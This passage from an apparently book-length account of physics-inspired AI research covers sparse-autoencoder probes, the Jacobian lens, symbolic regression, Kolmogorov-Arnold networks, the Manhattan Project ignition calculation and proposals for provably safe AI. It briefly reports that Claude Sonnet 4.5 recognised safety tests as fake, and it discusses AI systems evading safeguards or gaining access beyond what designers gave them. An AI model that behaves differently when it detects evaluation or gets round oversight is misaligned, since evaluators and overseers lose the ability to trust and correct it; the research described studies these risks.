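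An Anthropic team that included Tom Henighan, another trained physicist, had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that this result came from one dataset and a weak comparison. In their own tests, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both read only one token. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could too.

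They nearly made the same mistake. Using one autoencoder entry, they found that a well-known set of grammar examples contained many wrong labels. This looked like a success for the method until they found that logistic regression could reveal the errors too. They published both findings. This is a good example of researchers checking a method they favoured, though only limited credit is due to physics. They did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Neel Nanda, who had led the analysis of grokking, is listed as the paper's primary senior author, and Tegmark gave advice.

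The result does not undermine the weekday circles, because Engels and colleagues had tested those by intervention. It is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because classification is only one use for an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they did not mean it as a wholesale critique.

### Anthropic and the 2026 paper

SCAI reported in April 2025 that the University of California, Berkeley, had accepted Kantamneni for a doctorate. By July 2026 he and Gurnee were publishing from Anthropic, according to an author list in slides by Liang (2026). Michaud has continued to work on theory and co-wrote the 2026 paper on "learning mechanics".

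In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which partly avoids the weakness of probes because it relies on the model's own behaviour instead of labels. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in a token's activation would change the final layer at that token and at later ones, then average the results over a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by this average, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. Physicists study materials in a similar way, by applying a small push and measuring the response.

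In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, it showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could lead the model to behave harmfully where it otherwise had not. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the whole set of word-like representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

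They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions. Removing the representations implanted by the training largely undid the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the model used them than any probe can give.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, that its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and that averaging over many texts can miss what an activation does in a particular text. They compare their findings with global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

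Gurnee had looked to neuroscience in 2023, when he and Tegmark suggested that the brain's place cells might inspire work on language models. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the new paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's lead authors, and Anthropic revised the paper partly in response. Their commentary is therefore well informed but not a fully independent check. Outsiders can begin an independent check with the lens readings available for openly released models.

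## Symbolic regression and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Before Tegmark's group looked for circles and helices inside language models, it worked on an older problem, finding the formula behind a table of measurements. Even with the world's best tables of planetary positions, Johannes Kepler needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that Mars moves in an ellipse. Symbolic regression automates this search. The user supplies a table whose rows each list some inputs and the corresponding output, and a program looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs.

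Physicists came to the automated version fairly late, as they did to learning curves. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer traces it to the 1970s, when Pat Langley's program BACON began to rediscover simple physical laws from idealised data. Later programs copied evolution by mutating and combining a population of formulas and keeping the ones that fitted best. By 2019 the strongest of these was probably the commercial program Eureqa.

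### AI Feynman

With 16 symbols to choose from, each symbol added to a formula multiplies the number of strings to check by up to 16. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) avoided most of this search by relying on features that formulas in physics tend to share: the quantities have units, the curves are smooth, and the formula often has a symmetry or splits into parts with no variables in common.

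Their program starts with the units, which must be the same on both sides of an equation. This usually lets it combine the inputs into fewer ratios that have no units. It then fits polynomials of up to the fourth degree. If none fits, it tries every formula it can write with a fixed set of symbols, shortest first, until one matches or time runs out. It also repeats these steps on transformed outputs, such as the square or the logarithm. Squaring the formula for the distance between two points, for example, removes the square root and leaves a polynomial.

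If all this fails, the program trains a neural network on the table. To test for a symmetry, it has to know what the output would be if two inputs rose by the same amount, and the table rarely contains that row. The network fills in the missing rows. If adding the same number to *x*₁ and *x*₂ never changes the output, the formula depends only on their difference, and one variable can replace two. The program runs similar tests for sums, products and ratios. It also checks whether the formula splits into two factors. If *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *g*(*x*₁) × *h*(*x*₂), then for any constants *c*₁ and *c*₂

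*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) × *f*(*c*₁, *c*₂) = *f*(*x*₁, *c*₂) × *f*(*c*₁, *x*₂)

and the network can estimate all four values. Whenever a test succeeds, the program starts again from the beginning on the smaller problem.

Newton's law of gravitation uses nearly every step. The table has nine inputs: the constant *G*, two masses, and three coordinates for each body.

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)²]

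The program uses the units to reduce the nine inputs to six ratios, such as *m*₂/*m*₁ and *y*₂/*x*₁. With the network's help, it finds that the formula depends on two pairs of ratios only through the difference within each pair, which leaves four variables. It then finds that the mass ratio is a separate factor, and the rest of the formula becomes a polynomial once the program inverts it. The run took about 100 minutes and needed a million rows of data, with random errors no larger than about one part in 100,000.

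Udrescu and Tegmark compared their program with Eureqa, allowing each up to two hours of computing time per equation:

| Equations | Solved by AI Feynman | Solved by Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder ones from other physics textbooks | 90% | 15% |
| Formulas that other researchers had made up | 66.7% | 48.9% |

Udrescu and Tegmark regard the 100 Feynman equations as training data, because they adjusted AI Feynman while working on them. They chose the 20 harder equations only after fixing the program's settings, so its 90 per cent success rate on those is more trustworthy. The program did not depend heavily on being told the units, since it still solved 93 of the 100 without them. The paper's conclusions give Eureqa's success rate on the Feynman equations as 68 per cent instead of 71.

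It failed on two of the 20. One was the formula for the power of gravitational waves, which splits into two factors. The network's estimates were too rough for the program to detect the split, and a brute-force search would have taken about two years. The other was a formula from an electromagnetism textbook, which would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe to find by brute force.

### What the test left out

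Udrescu and Tegmark filled their tables with random numbers, nearly all between 1 and 5. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues objected that even constants were randomized, so the speed of light varied from row to row. Friction (a coefficient times a force) and the force on a charge (the charge times the electric field) became the same problem, the product of two numbers from the same range. About a quarter of the equations had at least one such duplicate. The tables also had no irrelevant columns, although an experimenter who does not yet know the law cannot tell which measurements matter.

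Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 datasets with constants at their real values and inputs in realistic ranges. They then made a second copy of each and added one to three columns of meaningless random numbers. They ran eight programs, including the later version described in *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) and Cranmer's PySR. The table shows how many formulas each of these two recovered, ignoring errors in a constant:

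| Datasets | AI Feynman | PySR |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (30) | 9 | 18 |
| Medium (40) | 1 | 12 |
| Hard (50) | 1 | 2 |
| Easy, with irrelevant columns (30) | 0 | 6 |
| Medium, with irrelevant columns (40) | 0 | 2 |
| Hard, with irrelevant columns (50) | 0 | 0 |

AI Feynman recovered 11 of the 120 formulas without the extra columns and none with them. These results don't mean that the original scores were wrong. In SRBench, a comparison of 14 programs by La Cava and colleagues, AI Feynman had found more of the original Feynman formulas than any other program. It did very well on the test its designers had built, but that test did not closely resemble discovery.

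A close fit was also weak evidence that a program had found the law. The program uDSR fitted all 30 easy datasets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999, but recovered the correct formula for only 15. Another program, DSR, produced formulas that fitted the tables with irrelevant columns this closely, but about 45 per cent of those formulas used at least one irrelevant column.

*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) also calls the original ranges "not realistic", but gives more weight to another flaw, that the program receives the physical constants as inputs. For example, AI Feynman solved Planck's law for the radiation of hot objects in 22 seconds from a table with five inputs: frequency, temperature, Planck's constant, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant. The units alone reduce these to a single ratio. A scientist who did not already have Planck's constant would have had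 to find it together with the formula. AI Feynman could work out a constant that multiplied or was added to a whole expression, but Udrescu and Tegmark acknowledged that it could not adjust constants elsewhere in a formula, as Eureqa could.

### PySR

Cranmer wrote PySR for use in astrophysics and designed it to handle formulas with unknown constants. Like Eureqa, it is an evolutionary program, and by default it keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each. It repeatedly picks 12 formulas from a population, copies one of the best, and changes the copy at random, for example by swapping a plus sign for a multiplication sign. The copy then replaces the oldest formula in the population. Removing the oldest formula instead of the worst makes it harder for one early success to take over the population.

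PySR occasionally simplifies its formulas and adjusts their constants with a standard optimisation method. It does not simplify after every change, because a pointless formula can lead to a useful one. For example, *x* × *x* − *x* × *x* is always zero, but a single change can turn it into *x* × *x* − *x* × *y*. At the end, PySR reports the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and the user chooses among them.

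To test PySR, Cranmer collected nine laws that scientists had originally found by fitting data, and used the historical measurements where he could get them. For Hubble's law, he copied the data from the 1929 paper. He gave six programs five attempts at each law, with an hour of computing time per attempt and no physical constants. PySR found seven of the laws in all five attempts, including Kepler's third law, Newton's law of gravitation and the ideal gas law, for a total of 35 successes in 45 attempts. DSR, the next best, had 22. A neural network trained for weeks on billions of invented formulas found none of the laws.

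None of the six programs found Planck's law or Rydberg's formula for the light that hydrogen emits. Cranmer judged the answers by eye and warned that he was more likely to run his own program, PySR, properly than other people's. AI Feynman was not among the six, so the best comparison between it and PySR is by Matsubara and colleagues, who did not test a program of their own. In their tests, PySR recovered nearly three times as many formulas as AI Feynman but still missed most of them.

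Udrescu and Tegmark ended their paper by looking forward to the day when a computer, like Kepler, would discover a useful and previously unknown formula in physics. Judging by the evidence Cranmer lists, PySR has come closer to this than AI Feynman. Researchers have used it to find new formulas for cloud cover, astrophysical relations and international trade. In each case a person chose the variables and decided which formula made sense, so PySR helped the researchers more than it replaced them.

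In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled the number of programs in SRBench, a shared benchmark for symbolic regression, and asked the field to keep updating it. One reason to do so is Radwan and colleagues' warning, repeated in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), that a benchmark becomes less useful as people tune their programs to it.

### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

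In 2024 Tegmark and his student Ziming Liu, who had worked on the group's theory of grokking, put the search for formulas inside the neural network itself. They took the idea from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. For any continuous function *f* of *n* variables, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous functions of one variable, Φ and φ, such that

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(*x*_p) )

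where *p* runs from 1 to *n* and *q* from 1 to 2*n* + 1. To compute *f*, one transforms each variable separately, adds up the results, transforms each of these sums, and adds again. With two variables there are five sums, ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. The formula is exact, as *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) stresses, while the better-known theorem about ordinary neural networks promises only a good approximation. Addition is therefore the only operation on two numbers that anyone needs, and everything else happens one variable at a time.

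This sounds like a recipe for a neural network, but researchers disagreed about whether it was one. In a 1989 paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant", Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued that the inner functions, though the same for every *f*, are so jagged that a network could not learn or store them well. The outer functions depend on *f* and may be just as hard to describe as *f* itself. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 with "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant", pointing out that if a small error in *f* is acceptable, ordinary smooth units can approximate the jagged functions.

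Both had a point. Results going back to the mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin rule out a smooth version of the theorem. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that the universal inner functions cannot in general have continuous derivatives. Kůrková's answer shows that approximation is still possible but gives little information about how large the network has to be.

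### How a KAN works

In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the theorem's one-variable functions and addition but dropped its fixed structure of two layers and 2*n* + 1 sums, so a network can have any number of layers of any width. In an ordinary network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the total. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own adjustable curve, and the nodes only add.

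Multiplication is the simplest interesting case, since a KAN has no way to multiply directly. It can use the identity

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²] / 2

The network needs two inputs, two middle nodes and one output, which makes six connections. The curves leading to the first middle node leave *x* and *y* unchanged, so that node holds *x* + *y*. The curves leading to the second square them, so that node holds *x*² + *y*². One of the last two curves squares the first node's value and halves it, the other multiplies the second node's value by −½, and the output adds the results. For *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, the middle nodes hold 7 and 25, and the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12. The network uses six one-variable functions, all smooth, while the theorem's general recipe for two variables uses fifteen.

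Each curve is mainly a *spline*, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the points of a grid. A spline with *G* intervals has *G* + 3 parameters, so with five intervals each connection has at least eight, compared with one in an MLP. A KAN can therefore have fewer parameters than an MLP only if it has far fewer connections.

Users can make the grid finer after training by fitting a more detailed spline to each learned curve and then continuing to train. When the true curve is smooth, halving the spacing of a cubic spline cuts its error by a factor of about 2⁴ = 16. The squared error then falls by a factor of about 256 while the number of parameters roughly doubles, so the exponent is about 8. This exponent does not depend on the number of variables, whereas Sharma and Kaplan's exponent for ordinary networks shrinks as the dimension of the data grows. This is why Liu, Wang and colleagues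 claim that KANs have faster scaling laws than MLPs. But their argument assumes that a KAN of fixed shape can represent the function with smooth curves, and Vitushkin's result means that the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem does not guarantee this.

To get a formula out of the network, users train it with a penalty that shrinks unimportant curves, then prune the nodes that hardly affect the output. They can then plot the remaining curves. If one looks like a sine or a square, they replace it with that function, adjusting its scale and position, and train again to refine the constants. Once they have replaced every curve with a known function, the network can be written as a formula. AI Feynman and PySR search through formulas directly, while a KAN fits the data first and lets a person recognise the functions it has learned.

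### What Liu, Wang and colleagues claimed

In their best-known result, a KAN with about a hundred parameters solved a differential equation with a hundredth of the squared error of an MLP with about ten thousand. They also presented examples from knot theory and physics, in which KANs helped researchers rediscover known laws. The main drawback they reported was that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters.

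Some of the accuracy tests favoured KANs by design. *Singularity Formation* (2026) reviews these tests and describes five functions that the researchers constructed because they knew a smooth KAN could represent them. One depends on a single variable, so a KAN with one connection is enough, and another fits the same six-connection shape as *xy*. These functions are a reasonable sanity check, since the scaling argument would be wrong if a KAN could not learn them, but they are weak evidence about functions whose structure nobody knows beforehand. The researchers also ran some harder tests, comparing KANs with MLPs adapted to pick up fine detail.

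The first version of the paper, from April 2024, presented KANs as promising alternatives to MLPs, "opening opportunities for further improving today's deep learning models". The Transformers behind language models contain MLPs, so this suggested that large models might benefit too, and the paper attracted a lot of attention. One of its reviewers wrote in the forum thread *KAN Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* that it was a good paper but "more hype than substance", arguing that the theorem plays almost no role in it and that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation functions.

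KANs are more similar to ordinary networks than their name suggests. The adjustable curves in a KAN are splines, which are weighted sums of fixed, bump-shaped functions, and the adjustable numbers are the weights. A KAN node therefore applies fixed functions to its inputs, multiplies the results by adjustable weights and adds them up. An MLP neuron also multiplies by weights and adds, but it applies its one fixed curve afterwards. KANs were also not the first networks to build on the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem. *RPN* (2024) lists three earlier attempts and a related design for image processing.

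### Comparisons at equal cost

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two kinds of network when they had the same number of parameters or used the same number of arithmetic operations. KANs did better at representing symbolic formulas, but MLPs generally did better on ordinary machine learning tasks, images, text and audio.

They then gave the MLPs spline activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on symbolic formulas, so much of the KANs' advantage there came from the splines. The splines added little on the other tasks, where MLPs already led. Liu, Wang and colleagues had reported that KANs could learn new data without losing what they had learned before, because changing one piece of a spline leaves distant pieces unchanged. Yu and colleagues tested this claim with a standard test in which a network learns new categories in stages, and KANs forgot more than MLPs.

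Shukla and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on differential equations, which are closer to what KANs were meant for. They also included operator networks, which learn to turn one function into another, such as a starting temperature pattern into a later one. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, they found that KANs could be unstable and were very sensitive to grid size and spline order. Modern MLPs were often more robust and used less computing power.

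Later studies disagree about individual tasks, partly because they control for different things. *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) found KANs clearly better at simulating physical systems when both networks were shallow. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN had far fewer parameters and trained much faster. KANs therefore do not always take longer to train, because a small one may be enough.

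*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It used both networks to calculate the energy of Skyrmions, which are stable twists in a field. The true solution has the lowest possible energy, so a lower value is better. The KAN's energy was 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than that of an MLP on default settings. When the researchers changed the MLP's activation function and tuned its learning rate, the gap fell below 10⁻⁴. Which network was ahead then depended on whether both had the same number of passes through the data or the same training time. KANs also succeeded more often at equal passes, but not at equal time.

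Comparing a new design with a badly tuned old one therefore tends to favour the new one. Porian and colleagues found a similar effect in the 2020 scaling laws, where poor settings for small models distorted the advice about model size. The Skyrmion study still recommends KANs as the safer default for its own problem, and found that they used their parameters more efficiently in networks with about 400 to 10,000 parameters. Most of the evidence for KANs comes from networks of roughly this size or smaller, far below the scale of a language model.

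### What KANs are for now

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues limited the claim that KANs outperform MLPs to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". They also wrote in the summary that training is slow and that making it more efficient needed more research. In the notes that accompany their code, they concede that their problems are "smaller than typical machine learning tasks" but describe the scale as typical for science. Liu explains in a note to users that he had small examples from mathematics and physics in mind, and tells people in machine learning not to expect a part they can just plug in.

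The follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Meet Science* (2024), added nodes that multiply, so a network no longer has to rebuild *xy* from squares. This is a sensible improvement, though it gives up the theorem's central idea that addition is enough. Other researchers have replaced the spline curves instead. *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) lists versions that use wavelets, Fourier series and several families of polynomials.

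KANs are now mostly a tool for scientists and engineers. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) covers forecasts of satellite traffic, the behaviour of sand under load and the properties of electrolytes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites work on the equations that describe matter in the universe, on floating structures at sea and on hardware built to run KANs. *LabelKAN* (2026) uses them to study which birds live together. It trains more slowly, but the network is smaller and an ecologist can inspect its curves. A few groups have tried KANs in AI research itself. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025), for example, tests them in world models, which predict what will happen when an agent acts. In the comparisons that matched computing resources, KANs have not established a clear role in language or vision.

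### When a short formula exists

AI Feynman, PySR and KANs all work best when the answer is a short formula made of familiar functions. Physicists have good reason to expect such formulas in their own subject, because the laws in Feynman's lectures mostly relate a few measurable quantities through a few operations. Udrescu and Tegmark note that nobody fully understands why so many useful formulas take this form. Their program solved only 66.7 per cent of the made-up formulas, which used the same elementary functions as the physical ones but mostly lacked the symmetries and separable parts it was built to exploit.

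Outside textbook problems, it is often unclear whether a concise formula exists. *ParFam* (2023) points out that nobody knows this for the real datasets in SRBench, which also includes equations. In one of these datasets, the task is to predict a car's price from its width, height and length. A program will always return its best short formula, but the price also depends on brand and fashion, which are not in the data.

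Language is probably a worse case. If Michaud and Tegmark are right that predicting text takes very many separate skills, no short formula predicts the next word, and a network designed to find one has little advantage. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since KANs led on formulas and trailed on text, images and sound. Small parts of a language model can still be simple. GPT-J, for example, represents numbers as a helix, but the researchers who found this were studying addition, which has a short formula.

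A short formula that fits the data well can be a coincidence. One of the nine laws in Cranmer's test was Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule that gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ in units of the Earth's distance, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on outwards. PySR found it in all five attempts. The rule gives 38.8 for Neptune, which astronomers discovered in 1846, but the true distance is about 30.

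## Safety research programmes that came from physics

Tegmark's group built its probes and formula-finding programs to understand AI systems. Physicists have also asked more directly whether these systems are safe. Some want to calculate how dangerous a system would be before anyone builds it, or to prove that it cannot do certain things. Others use theories from statistical physics to track what a network learns, hoping to notice anything dangerous as it forms.

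### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so if the bomb heated the air enough, each fusion might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos, and he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report.

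The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air's electrons would cool it by giving off radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the cooling. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worse. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough would fuse. The cooling was still faster at every temperature they considered. At lower temperatures it was thousands of times faster, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post that reconstructs the calculation. At around 100 billion degrees it was only about 1.6 times faster, the one feature of the result that the physicists called "disquieting", as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

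A bomb could not have heated enough air to anywhere near that temperature. A small pocket of hot air loses its fastest particles to the cold air around it, so the bomb would have had to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius. Heating the nuclei in that sphere to 100 billion degrees takes roughly the energy of 20,000 megatons of TNT. The first bomb, tested in July 1945 at the Trinity site in New Mexico, released about 0.02 megatons, and at most 1 per cent of that could have heated the air in this way. It fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

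Bethe (1946) explained to the public why physicists could trust calculations of this kind. The nuclei would collide at lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory, and experiments had always confirmed the theory for such collisions. Even when he allowed for a resonance (an unexpected jump in the reaction rate) of the greatest possible strength, the result was still many powers of ten below a chain reaction. He also cited the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water and burn over millions or billions of years instead of exploding. They reach up to 20 million degrees, against about a million degrees in the air around a bomb. He considered this weaker evidence because astronomers had worked out the temperatures of stars partly from theory. He wanted a new calculation before any test of an improved bomb.

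Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain than Bethe. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In a recording on Web of Stories, a participant in the wartime project, apparently Teller, describes how physicists later did that work, through measurements at Oak Ridge and calculations by Lowell Wood. In 1979 Wood and Thomas Weaver calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they held twenty times more deuterium than they do, and that the bomb would then need a yield of 20 million megatons.

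### The Compton constant

The popular belief that the physicists accepted a small chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives her figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that ignition was impossible, that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had not seen the calculations anyway.

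In 2025 Tegmark named a proposed safety measure after this doubtful number. He wants companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also thinks if several companies used a standard method, they would face political pressure to act on the results. He and three MIT students had just published a paper on how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones.

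But the physicists at Los Alamos did not calculate a probability. They showed that one rate exceeded another under assumptions chosen to favour disaster. Little of what they relied on has an equivalent in AI:

| The bomb calculation | AI |
|---|---|
| Theory of nuclear collisions, confirmed by experiment | No tested theory of how a trained network will behave in a new situation |
| Pessimistic assumptions about each unknown rate | Researchers can assume that a system is hostile and test whether their safeguards hold |
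| A fixed amount of energy in the bomb | A system may be able to obtain more computing power or access than its designers gave it |
| Stars as a natural comparison | No natural example of a superintelligence under human control |

The second row is the most promising, and Redwood Research has developed tests of this kind, but it is hard to know which assumptions are pessimistic enough. More reactive nitrogen is always more dangerous, so the physicists could assume the highest possible reaction rate without knowing the true one. Nobody has a similar upper limit on how cleverly an AI system might evade a safeguard. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them, as Gurnee and colleagues found with Claude.

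In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a laboratory calculates a one-in-a-million chance of losing control, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the chance is really 1 per cent. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The best way to reduce that risk is to check the argument, since a more precise calculation would hardly change the total.

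Even nuclear physicists made large errors. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons when its designers had expected about 6. An "oft reported" explanation (Bates and Chadwick, 2024, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*) is that the designers wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. The argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere had a margin of about 100 million, so an error of two and a half times would not have threatened it. An error of that size would matter a great deal if a laboratory put the chance of losing control of its AI system at 2 per cent.

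Tegmark's proposal may still be useful, because a company that has to publish a figure also has to publish the assumptions behind it, which outsiders can then criticise. The figure itself should carry little weight until somebody can say what measurement would show it was wrong.

### Safety by proof

In 2023 Tegmark had proposed something more ambitious with Steve Omohundro, who also has a physics doctorate. In *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), they propose that AI write programs with mathematical proofs that they meet stated requirements. Computer chips would run only programs with valid proofs. George Necula had proposed attaching proofs to code in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro add a comparison from physics, saying that running forbidden code on such a chip would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

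Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code, and people could trust it even if they did not trust the AI that found the proof. The number of possible strings to search grows exponentially with the proof's length. If a proof of length 40 needed a search through 2⁴⁰ strings, about a trillion, splitting it into two proofs of length 20 would cut the search to about 2 million. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected AI to become very good at finding proofs by breaking problems into parts. They cited a program from Meta that proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2022.

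They do not expect the final programs to be neural networks, which are too messy to prove things about. Instead, an AI would study a trained network, work out what algorithm it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. AI Feynman and KANs attempt something similar with formulas, but this task is far harder. The best results so far are for much smaller systems. With great effort, people have written an operating system kernel, seL4, together with proofs of its properties.

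The main objection is that a proof is only as good as its description of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also report that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the right code would have met its specification, even though that code was easy to guess.

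Requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" are much harder to write down, so Tegmark and Omohundro begin with simpler ones. Their plan would eventually need DNA synthesis machines that run only when given a proof that the molecule is harmless, but nobody can state that requirement formally without a reliable model of human biology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Gaps in knowledge of biology and psychology are more worrying, because the physics of everyday objects is unlikely to change much.

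Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. In practice, though, a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe.

The two of them wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) with a larger group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It divides the problem into a model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Supporters answer the main objection by saying that the model of the world does not have to be complete. It can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and the system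 can hand over to a simple backup when the world stops matching the model.

A warehouse robot shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It stops in 0.7 metres and 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, so a robot that always brakes when someone is 1.9 metres away will stop before they meet. This holds whatever AI is steering the robot, as long as a separate device controls the brakes. If there is oil on the floor and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance is 6.4 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is false, so the robot may hit someone.

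Designers can assume from the start that the floor is oily and accept that the warehouse will run more slowly, just as the physicists at Los Alamos assumed that nitrogen was highly reactive. This works for brakes because the designers know which numbers matter and whether a higher or lower value is worse. Proof is therefore promising for machines, chips and cryptography, but much less so for an AI system that advises a government or talks to the public.

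### The shape of the loss surface

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory using algebraic geometry and the concept of *free energy* from statistical physics, which balances low energy against the number of ways a system can be arranged. Ice has lower energy than water, but water has many more arrangements, so ice melts once it is warm enough for the number of arrangements to outweigh the difference in energy. In Watanabe's theory, the loss acts as the energy, and the arrangements are the settings of a network's parameters that work almost equally well.

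One can picture the loss as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. In simple statistical models, the best setting lies at the bottom of a bowl. In neural networks, many settings usually compute the same function, so the bottom contains flat valleys and places where valleys cross. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. The table shows what share of all settings has a loss below a given threshold:

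| Loss | Shape at the bottom | Share below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | Bowl | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 |
| *a*² | Valley | 10% | 1% | ½ |
| (*ab*)² | Two crossing valleys | 33% | 5.6% | ½ |

The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly the share shrinks as the threshold falls. In the bowl, the share is proportional to the threshold, so λ is 1. In the valley, it is proportional to the square root of the threshold, so λ is 1/2. The crossing valleys also have a λ of 1/2, but an extra logarithmic factor makes their share larger. A small λ means that many settings are nearly as good as the best one, and a network can find such a solution with few examples.

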